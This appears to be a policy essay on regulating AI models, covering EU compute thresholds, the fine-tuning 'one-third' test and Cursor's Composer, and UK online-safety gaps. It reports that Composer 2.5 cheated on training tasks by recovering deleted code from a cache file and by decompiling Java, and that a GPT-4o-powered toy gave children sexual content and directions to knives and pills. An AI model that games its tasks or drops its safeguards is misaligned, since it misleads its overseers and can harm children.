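A first filter will make mistakes, so the reply depends on how well they can be corrected. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how to correct mistakes in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on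 its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. That power could cover a distilled model or a successor to o1-mini. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

Whether these corrections work depends on how actively the Commission uses them. Providers of models below the threshold do not have to notify the Commission, so officials or the scientific panel would have to identify a powerful small model themselves. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that listed reviewing the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

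The filter argument is weaker for the state laws because they give no official the power to add a model below 10^26. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepted that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

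### Regulating use

The best-known case for regulating use comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, sets it out for the firm. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law already prohibits most of the harm that people can do with AI, such as fraud and discrimination, whatever tool they use.
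2. A rule about how engineers build models doesn't change whether a fraudster is liable, so it does not directly protect consumers.
3. Large companies can afford lawyers to deal with such rules and start-ups can't, so the rules reduce competition.
4. Governments left the internet's technical protocols alone and held the people and services that used them responsible, and the internet flourished.
5. Governments should therefore regulate how people use AI. They should enforce existing law, train prosecutors to handle AI cases, and add new rules only where there is evidence of a risk.

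The first premise is sound for many everyday harms. A person who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings has committed fraud, and a prosecutor doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train the model. The third premise is weaker than it was when Perault wrote in January 2025, because the three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It still applies to broader laws, such as the EU's, which has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

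The fourth premise relies on a doubtful comparison between models and email protocols. A protocol delivers a message unchanged, whereas a model composes the message, and its training affects what it writes. Perault also compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not dictate how companies make them. Yet existing law can hold the manufacturer responsible if the head flies off a badly made hammer and injures the user.

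The main weakness in the argument for regulating use is that some dangers, like those of a faulty hammer, come from properties the user can neither see nor change. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an advanced system that blackmails or defrauds its own users. Punishing misuse does nothing in that case, because the user is the victim. Standard tests may not reveal such a property either, as with the GPT-4o copies trained on insecure code, so a rule for the company using the model would not fit the risk. Punishment after the event is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic, because no court could fully compensate the victims.

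Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on use can cost more than rules on models. They cite HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both a plan and an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This criticism of the bill is fair, but it doesn't apply to Perault, who wants prosecutors to enforce existing law rather than have employers write assessments.

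Leicht adds in *AI Is Not A Product* that some harm builds up across many uses, none of which looks serious alone. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, as some researchers believe, no decision about a single phone or app would have prevented it. AI companions could have a similar effect. This objection doesn't apply only to use-based rules, though, because a compute threshold or a spending test would also miss the effect.

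### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer the trigger for regulation. They argue first that some of the worst risks do not come from the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a powerful algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that checks its safety decisions. Risks can also arise when models interact. In one of their examples, a company has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Both might pass a rule that assessed each model separately, though the company could create a serious danger by using them together.

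Their second premise is that companies change more slowly than models. Between five and ten American firms work at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Legislators can follow that spending more easily than the firms' training methods. The third premise is that American law already regulates the company in fast-changing industries. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks and insurers largely as firms because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A developer that keeps updating its models and the software around them is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer.

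They conclude from these premises that the law should cover any company above a certain size. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spend, or plan to spend, more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year. This would cover the start-up with no revenue that escapes the heavier state duties. It would also remove the need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A covered company could report on major new capabilities at regular intervals, and separately before any decision likely to increase them substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model. The duties could range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants, and they take no position on how strict the duties should be.

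A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Banking and labour law have long had ways to treat connected firms as one, and the state laws already add affiliates' revenue together. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to spot. The sample trigger relies less on a technical definition than a compute test does, but it still has to define which AI research counts. Accountants would have to decide whether to include the cost of a data centre, or of an engineer who works partly on search.

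The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies and individuals far below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and admit they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the largest developers, whose systems will pose risks of their own, and they suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement.

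By late 2026, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, both of which solved most of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test. A law that applies to companies based on their spending might cover the models' developers, if those companies spend enough and an American regulator can reach them. The law would not cover a criminal group that downloads one of the models and retrains it on rented chips.

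### Matching the approach to the risk

A law can combine these approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed version, with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties, as a possible step towards their own proposal. The state laws are close to that. They apply to a developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but a large developer's safety framework must also cover matters such as the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models.

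Rules on models are best suited to dangerous abilities that anyone with a copy of the weights would have, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful. Only the developer can filter the training data, and it has to do so before releasing a model that others can copy. Training compute is a reasonable way to identify the most advanced of these models, but a poor way to identify small ones that specialise in a dangerous subject.

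Rules on companies work better for stolen algorithms, sabotage, weak internal controls and dangers that arise from several models together. A regulator dealing with these needs to see how the company behaves, and would not learn enough from a report on each finished model.

Rules on use fit best when the harm depends on the setting. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race, or a tutoring app that addresses a ten-year-old as an adult, can cause harm with a model that is suitable elsewhere. The homework company knows the child's age and writes the prompt, so a duty to protect children could prevent the dangerous meal plan if the fault lay in the prompt or in how the company handled the child's age.

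Using all three approaches can create overlapping requirements. Leicht complains that the EU AI Act can subject one system to general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. Even together, the three approaches can miss an important party. The tutoring specialist uses too little computation to reach the model thresholds and spends far too little to meet a test of company size. It sells a tuned model to an app company and never deals with the child, so a rule on use would probably fall on the app company, which cannot see what the fine-tuning changed.

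## Who answers for a model after someone else fine-tunes it?

The EU has a rule for firms like the tutoring specialist, although it covers very few of them. Under a recital of the AI Act, a fine-tuned general-purpose model may count as a new model, but the Act does not settle when the firm that fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, answers that question. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to them.

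### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Such changes are hard to measure, so the Commission adds a test based on compute, which it calls indicative:

**M > C ÷ 3**

M is the modifier's training compute and C is the original model's. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. Training on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP for a model with 10 billion weights and ten times as much for one with 100 billion. A fixed threshold would have put a greater burden on firms that modify large models, even if they used no more data than other firms.

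Many modifiers don't know C because the original developer hasn't published it. A modifier that can't find or estimate C uses a substitute.

| What the modifier knows | Compute above which it normally becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's compute, or a fair estimate of it | One third of that figure |
| Only that the original model poses systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25 |
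| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23 |

The substitutes are strict, since each is a third of the lowest compute at which a model would normally enter its class. Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and did not disclose the figure. A third of that is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, sixty times the substitute. A modifier that has used more compute than the substitute therefore has a good reason to press the developer for the actual figure.

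A modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on only part of the original developer's duties. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

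The one-third allowance does not apply to the original developer. Any further training by the developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, however little compute it uses. If the developer of a systemic-risk model fine-tunes it on a few thousand bad examples, its existing duty to assess and reduce risk covers the result. An unrelated company that gives a downloaded copy the same training would normally have no obligations under these rules.

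Fine-tuning through a developer's own service falls between the two. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model. A customer who uploads examples to such a service never holds the weights, so the Commission might treat the developer as the modifier. The tutoring specialist works on a downloaded copy, so it could not shift responsibility in this way.

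### Composer 2 and its Chinese base

The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test at first and described it as primarily forward-looking. Within eight months, the coding company Cursor released a model that appears to meet it easily.

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that the model was based on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer intercepted traffic between Cursor's software and its servers and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model under a commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

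The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued the base training on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The rewards covered coding style and communication as well as correct code, so Cursor was shaping the model's behavior along with its skill.

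Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the rest from Cursor's own training (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Cursor says the next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (*Introducing Composer 2.5*), and puts its own share of that version's compute at 85 per cent (*Composer*).

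| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute from the Kimi base | About 25% | About 15% |
| Share from Cursor's training | About 75% | About 85% |
| Cursor's compute divided by the base's | 3 | 5.7 |
| Multiple of the one-third line | 9 | 17 |

These are a company's own round figures, and Cursor had an interest in playing down how much it relied on Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also reports Robinson's quarter as a share of pretraining, not of all compute. In reinforcement learning, moreover, a model spends much of its computing time producing practice attempts. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, and it is debatable whether practice attempts do. But these doubts hardly matter for Composer 2, because eight-ninths of Cursor's compute would have to be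 excluded before the ratio fell to the one-third threshold.

The more important threshold for Cursor may be 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the model's training compute. The model has 1.04 trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text, then another 15 trillion of text and images. The usual formula multiplies 6 by the active weights and the number of tokens, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold, but it leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning.

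When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines add the compute used to train those weights to the new model's total. If 5.8 × 10^24 is a quarter of Composer 2's total, that total is about 2.3 × 10^25. The same calculation for Composer 2.5 gives about 3.8 × 10^25. On these estimates, Cursor turned a model probably below the systemic-risk threshold into two above it. If both are general-purpose models and Cursor offers them in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission and meet the heaviest duties, unless it persuaded officials that they did not match the most advanced models. Neither would reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

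Cursor's experience also supports the Commission's argument about foresight. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5, the model began to cheat on practice tasks that required it to rewrite deleted features. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to recover part of a program it was supposed to reconstruct. Cursor caught the cheating with its own monitoring tools. Moonshot had released its weights months earlier and had no view of Cursor's training, so it could not have predicted or corrected the cheating.

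The responsible company may have changed since then. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor's coding product is now called Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor has said it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. The one-third test would not apply to that model, because Cursor and SpaceXAI would be its original developers.

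### Is a coding model general-purpose?

Cursor could avoid all of these duties if Composer were not a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. The best evidence that Composer is this kind of model comes from Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger, who told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" and could not write poems. He also said that Cursor had trained it only on code. The technical report calls it a "specialized model".

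The guidelines nevertheless make this argument hard to win. They treat code as a kind of text, so Composer counts as generating language, and its compute is more than a hundred times the 10^23 threshold. It is therefore general-purpose unless it proves to be an exception. Specialised training does not automatically make it an exception, since the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that models fine-tuned to be particularly good at one task may still be general enough to qualify.

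Composer also began as a general-purpose model, and further training on code would not necessarily erase what it had learned about tax or poetry. Cursor's report describes people using it to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs, a wider range of work than transcription. The report's benchmarks cover only software engineering, so they don't measure how much general ability remains. The Commission could test that quickly by giving Composer varied tasks outside programming. Composer probably counts as general-purpose, but Cursor's lawyers could cite Sanger's description to argue that it doesn't.

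Much of a model's ability to attack software can come from ordinary programming skill. If specialised models were exempt from the general-purpose rules, a company that trained a model heavily on code could claim the exemption just when the model's hacking ability had become most dangerous.

### A hundred-thousandth of the compute

The tutoring specialist presents the opposite problem. Suppose it starts from an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, the original training took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The specialist collects 50,000 tutoring conversations of about 1,000 tokens each and trains the model on them three times, or 150 million tokens in total. That takes 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. A single chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about 19 hours.

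In all the sample conversations, the tutor gives full and obliging answers, so the model learns to stop refusing pupils' requests. It now writes the week's meal plan that the original model would have refused. To reach the one-third threshold for this model, 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the specialist would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens, some 33,000 times as many as it used.

The example is invented, but experiments have found similar effects from very little training. *Deep Ignorance* reports that safeguards added after training failed within 30 million tokens of fine-tuning, less than 1/18,000 of the 550 billion tokens the models were first trained on. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can also cause emergent misalignment.

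A defender of the guidelines can reply that compute is only an indication. If a small fine-tune removed a highly capable model's refusals to help with chemical weapons, the Commission could argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, regardless of how much compute the fine-tune used. That reading fits the text, although a firm using so little compute would have no reason to expect it. It still doesn't cover the tutor, because the test considers generality, capabilities and systemic risk, not ordinary conduct. An over-obliging tutor is no more general or capable than a cautious one, and bad diet advice from one app is not a systemic risk.

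Even if the specialist did count as a provider, it would mainly have to write documents. Those could still be useful. If they told the homework company that the fine-tuning had rewarded full answers, the company could add a warning to its prompt and test the model on sensitive questions. But the specialist would have no duty under the general-purpose rules to run such tests itself, unless the original model posed systemic risk. (The separate rules for substantial modifications apply to high-risk systems.)

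### Measuring the change itself

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to decide when a modified model has become a new one. One is to test the original and modified models and compare their abilities or their answers to individual questions. The other is to use proxies such as the compute and data used in the modification. The European Commission (2025) says the study belongs to a series that informed its guidelines, which use compute as a proxy rather than a direct comparison of the models.

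Comparing answers would catch the tutoring specialist if someone asked about diets. But the result depends on the questions and the set-up, as Cursor's scores for its own model and the base model beneath it show.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, developer's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
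| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The modified model looks like a different model on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. But it scores less than a point above Moonshot's figure for the original on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software in several programming languages. A regulator who relied on CursorBench would have called the change significant, while one who relied on SWE-bench Multilingual might not have.

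Behavioural tests can also miss a fault that appears only under certain prompts, as the experiments with insecure code showed. A sensible combination would keep compute, which a firm can calculate before training, as the criterion for large modifications like Cursor's, and use a short set of behavioural tests for small modifications in sensitive settings. Someone would then have to decide which of the vast number of small modifications to test.

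### Almost two million models

Most public modifications appear on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload or download models. It hosted more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site. The total includes original models as well as derivatives, and many uploads get little or no use. Still, one official would need more than a century to spend an hour on each of a tenth of these models.

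Laufer and his co-authors borrowed methods from evolutionary biology. They used information from uploaders to build family trees linking each fine-tuned model to its parent, then looked at which traits changed between generations. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. The study compared recorded traits, such as licence, language and documentation, so we can infer little from it about how the models behave.

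Licences tended to become more permissive down the chain of modified models, often in breach of the parent model's terms. A developer might forbid certain uses of a model, and a modifier might then republish it under a licence that drops the restriction. Someone who downloads the second version may never learn of the restriction. Model cards, the pages that describe a model's training and limits, also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

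This loss of information weakens any rule that depends on modifiers knowing what they started with. To apply the one-third test, a modifier needs to know the original model's compute, or at least its size and the number of training tokens. A firm working on a copy of a copy may not know which model came first. Well-funded companies can also be careless about identifying the original model. Cursor didn't name its base model at a major launch, and VentureBeat questioned whether it had initially met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

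The test has another weakness when several firms modify a model in turn. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 units of compute, and three unrelated firms in turn each add 2 units to the previous version. The final model has had 6 units of extra training, two-thirds of the original amount. A single firm that added all 6 units would normally become a provider, but these three firms normally would not, because each used less than a third of the compute of either the original model or the version it received.

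### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues define modification more broadly than the Commission's compute test can capture. Their definition includes scaffolding, the software around a model that extends what it can do, which overlaps with the harness. A better harness can make a model more capable without training, so it adds nothing to M. Williams and colleagues set out three broad options for governments.

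Governments could put duties directly on modifiers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. These duties would fall on the party that knows what it changed. The drawback is that modifiers are numerous and varied, ranging from individuals to large corporations around the world. Williams and colleagues would therefore use criteria to select the modifiers most likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

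Small developers can face a burden far out of proportion to their work. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour for a chip, the specialist's 19 hours of training would cost $57. If the law required a $20,000 outside safety evaluation for every new version, it would cost about 350 times as much as the training. A large company could spread that cost over millions of users, but a five-person firm might release fewer corrections, including ones that made the model safer. A duty to name the base model, describe the added data and run a standard set of tests would cost far less.

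Governments could instead require upstream developers to guard against modification, for example by building in safeguards or restricting what others may change. There are few such developers, and they have money and expertise. They can filter dangerous biology out of the training data, as the *Deep Ignorance* study did. But if a modification gets past the developer's safeguards, the regulator may have no direct power over the modifier. The duty might also make developers too cautious. If Moonshot were held responsible for whatever Cursor did with Kimi, it might stop releasing its weights, which would hurt small firms that can't train their own models.

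As a third option, governments could clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers and publish voluntary guidance on good practice, without passing new rules. This would burden small firms the least, and careful ones would probably welcome the advice, but it would have little effect on someone who removes safeguards on purpose.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and including some duties to reduce modification risks in any law on upstream developers. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and prepare narrow duties in case those measures prove insufficient. This order makes sense for the dangers they emphasise, such as chemical and biological weapons, where the original developer can do a lot before release. It suits the tutoring specialist less well, because the original developer had already trained the model to be cautious and could hardly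 have predicted that someone would teach it to be an obliging tutor for ten-year-olds. For that kind of harm, a small duty on the specialist would reduce the risk more than a large one on the developer.

Such a duty need not depend on compute. Williams and colleagues mention a UK bill with a new offence aimed at AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence depends on the purpose of the modification, so it would apply to a fine-tune that took minutes as well as one that took months. A comparable trigger for the specialist could be selling a modified model for use by children. Such a trigger would be harder to apply if the modifier hides the purpose or the model has several uses.

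### Sites that host models

A hosting site deals with thousands of modifiers, which makes it an attractive target for regulators. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes Hugging Face as a potentially influential "chokepoint" for AI policy. The EU's general-purpose model rules put no provider duties on the site. When a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the Commission's guidelines treat the developer as the provider.

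The case for involving hosts is strongest when a model's page makes its purpose plain. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 35,000 image models on the hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai that people had modified to depict identifiable individuals. Most were on Civitai, and together they had nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 96 per cent depicted women, and many of the listings signalled that the model was for making intimate images without consent. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

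Making one of these variants could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The Commission's guidelines list an image model that took 200,000 hours of chip time to train. Fifteen minutes on one equally fast chip would be about 1/800,000 of that, so the one-third test would never apply to the people who make the variants. Most of them would also be hard to trace, while the site has a name and address and controls the downloads.

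The variants broke the sites' own terms of service but stayed up. The sites were able to remove them, but either didn't try hard enough or had too little incentive. A legal duty to remove such models after a complaint, or to check uploads that carry a real person's name, could reduce their spread. It would not recover copies that people had already downloaded, and some uploaders would move to sites in other countries or use less obvious names.

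Hosts are much less useful when the danger isn't visible on a model's page. A site could not tell from a file of weights and a short model card that a tutoring model had become too obliging. It would have to run each of nearly two million uploads and ask the right questions. A duty to do that would probably drive out small sites and lead large ones to reject anything from an unknown developer. A less demanding duty would require every upload to name its parent model and keep the parent's licence attached, which would slow the loss of information that Laufer and his co-authors found.

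Some modified models never appear on a public site. Cursor offers Composer only through its own product. During training, Fireworks AI ran the model to generate practice attempts and received updated weights after each step, so it knew the base model and part of the compute long before the public did. Under a rule for commercial hosts like Fireworks, regulators could ask them to confirm which model a customer started from. A rule written for download sites would not cover the tutoring specialist, which serves its model from a rented cloud computer and has no public page for it.

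## Why do some chatbots and AI apps fall outside the rules for online services?

The UK's Online Safety Act requires many online services to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Parliament defined those services mainly by how content reaches people, either from other users or through a search of the web. A chatbot that writes its own answers for one person neither passes on other users' content nor searches the web, so it can fall outside the Act. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT appeared, but Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, finds that it mostly reflects concerns from before AI chatbots. The gap now affects many people, since eight in 10 UK children and two-thirds of adults use AI chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) from Ofcom, the communications regulator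 that enforces the Act.

### Sharing, searching and pornography

The Act applies to three kinds of service, which Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes. User-to-user services let people share messages, images or other material with each other. Search services let people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio, and its main duty is to keep children out with effective age checks.

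Even a chatbot that fits one of these descriptions is only partly regulated. Images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or other users can see them (Ofcom, 2026).

| What the chatbot does | Status under the Act | What the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Answers one user from its own model | Outside | Nothing |
| Looks things up in a single database | Outside | Nothing |
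| Searches several websites | Search service | Material found through the search |
| Lets users share its answers with each other | User-to-user service | The shared answers |
| Can generate pornographic images | Pornography service | Children's access to them |

The homework app could move between these rows without any change to its model. It would probably fall outside the *Online Safety Act 2023* without a web search, but adding one might make it a search service. However, under the Act, a search engine doesn't count as part of a service if whoever controls the engine controls no other part of the service. A company that rents its search tool from another firm could therefore argue that it does not run a search service.

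The Act's duties to children cover content that encourages eating disorders, so a forum's provider would have to deal with the dangerous meal plan if a pupil posted it where others could read it. Those duties would probably not apply if the model wrote the same plan for one child.

Rei-Anderson raises further doubts about chatbots that do search, because the Act defines search results as content presented in response to a user's search request, and a chatbot often searches without the user asking it to. Some sites also let users design chatbots for others to talk to. In 2024 Ofcom wrote that anything such a chatbot produces is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions this, because user-generated content has to be something another user may encounter, and a private conversation with a chatbot usually isn't.

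### The Grok images

In January 2026 people were using xAI's chatbot Grok, through its account on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Bloomberg reported thousands of sexualised images in *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). According to PoliticsHome, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child abuse images, said it had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that Grok appeared to have created.

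Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, which offers Grok as a separate service, but announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service. X is a user-to-user service, so an image Grok posted on it was content other users could see. On the standalone service, the person who requested an image might be the only one who saw it.

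X was a subsidiary of xAI at the time, so one corporate group controlled the model, the chatbot and the social network. Common ownership usually prevents a wrong-layer problem, but it didn't here because the Act's duties apply to a particular service and the content on it. Ofcom could question X about images on X, but common ownership gave it no power over what Grok made elsewhere.

Other laws covered part of the gap. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and from 6 February so was creating or requesting one. The UK's data-protection regulator also opened an investigation into both companies. Ofcom could still examine whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography. The law firm Katten notes that Ofcom has also used the age-check rule against Novi, the company behind the AI service Joi.com. But age checks don't stop one adult from altering another adult's photograph.

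The Act does cover X, but that has not produced a quick result either. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could access some age-restricted pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then dropped the duties to protect children from the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content.

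### A power to rewrite the Act

The government responded by giving itself a power to change the Online Safety Act. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026 according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of AI services being used to commit or assist certain serious offences.

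The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines an AI service as an internet service with any part that can generate AI content, no matter how little of the service that content makes up. This could include a bank's help page or a recipe site with a chatbot. The minister can therefore exempt some kinds of service, set thresholds, and write different duties for different kinds. Regulations can also cover foreign services with links to the UK, and require providers to report child abuse material or deal with fraudulent advertisements.

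The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), from the Home Office and two other departments, says the government took a power to make the rules through regulations, instead of writing them into the bill, because it had not yet gathered evidence on which duties would work for chatbots and did not want to wait for another suitable bill once it had. This weakens scrutiny, since ministers will be changing an Act of Parliament through regulations, which both Houses must approve but can't normally amend.

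The consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. It is asking which services to cover and what they should have to do. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists image, video and audio generators among the services that could be covered, along with tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports a proposal for a new category of AI services under Ofcom. According to the Department, providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services generate illegal material. The maximum fine would be the greater of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

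If Parliament approves the regulations in 2027, the fix will come about four years after the original Act. The EU brought YouTube under its television directive thirteen years after the site launched.

Rei-Anderson doubts that widening the Act will be enough. Its risk assessments focus on how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which suits posts on a social network. But a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to attempt suicide causes harm even if the conversation never spreads. This is a strong objection to simply adding chatbots to the list of user-to-user services. It is a weaker objection to the power that Parliament later granted, because ministers can write new duties for AI services as well as extend the old ones. Ministers will have to write those new duties, though, and a duty to watch for illegal content in private conversations would raise the privacy problem that Rei-Anderson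 also describes.

The power covers only illegal content and serious offences, and better drafting of the regulations can't change that. A bad diet plan for a twelve-year-old is probably neither, and the Act's wider duties to children would still not apply to what the model writes. According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the government also plans to ban sexual chatbot conversations with minors and require breaks for users under 18. Neither measure would stop a chatbot from giving a child that diet plan.

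Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the government first set out its plans, told a Lords committee in November that the Act's designers chose a general duty of care because any list of dos and don'ts would soon be out of date (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The duty itself has aged fairly well, since assessing and reducing risk makes sense for a chatbot too. But it applies only to services on a list of types, and that list has aged badly for the reason Wright gave.

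### The bear that ran on GPT-4o

The Act does not make clear which company is the provider when an app uses another company's model. The News International describes the proposals as covering user-facing services, which suggests that the provider is the app company. But a model supplier's API is also an internet service that can generate content, so the definition in the new power is wide enough to include it.

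In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several talking toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One toy, a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and explained how to light a match. When they raised a sexual topic, it went into detail and introduced other sexual topics, including bondage and role play between a teacher and a pupil. With the user's age set to five, the Miko 3 robot told testers where to look for matches and plastic bags. A toy rocket made by Curio mostly refused to answer such questions or referred the child to an adult.

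In conversations that lasted up to an hour, the testers found that the toys' limits weakened as the talk went on. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so the results don't measure how often a child would hear such things in ordinary play. But children do talk to toys for a long time, and that August OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

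OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise minors. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit. Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. The news site Futurism reported that buyers could again choose OpenAI models, from the newer GPT-5.1 family.

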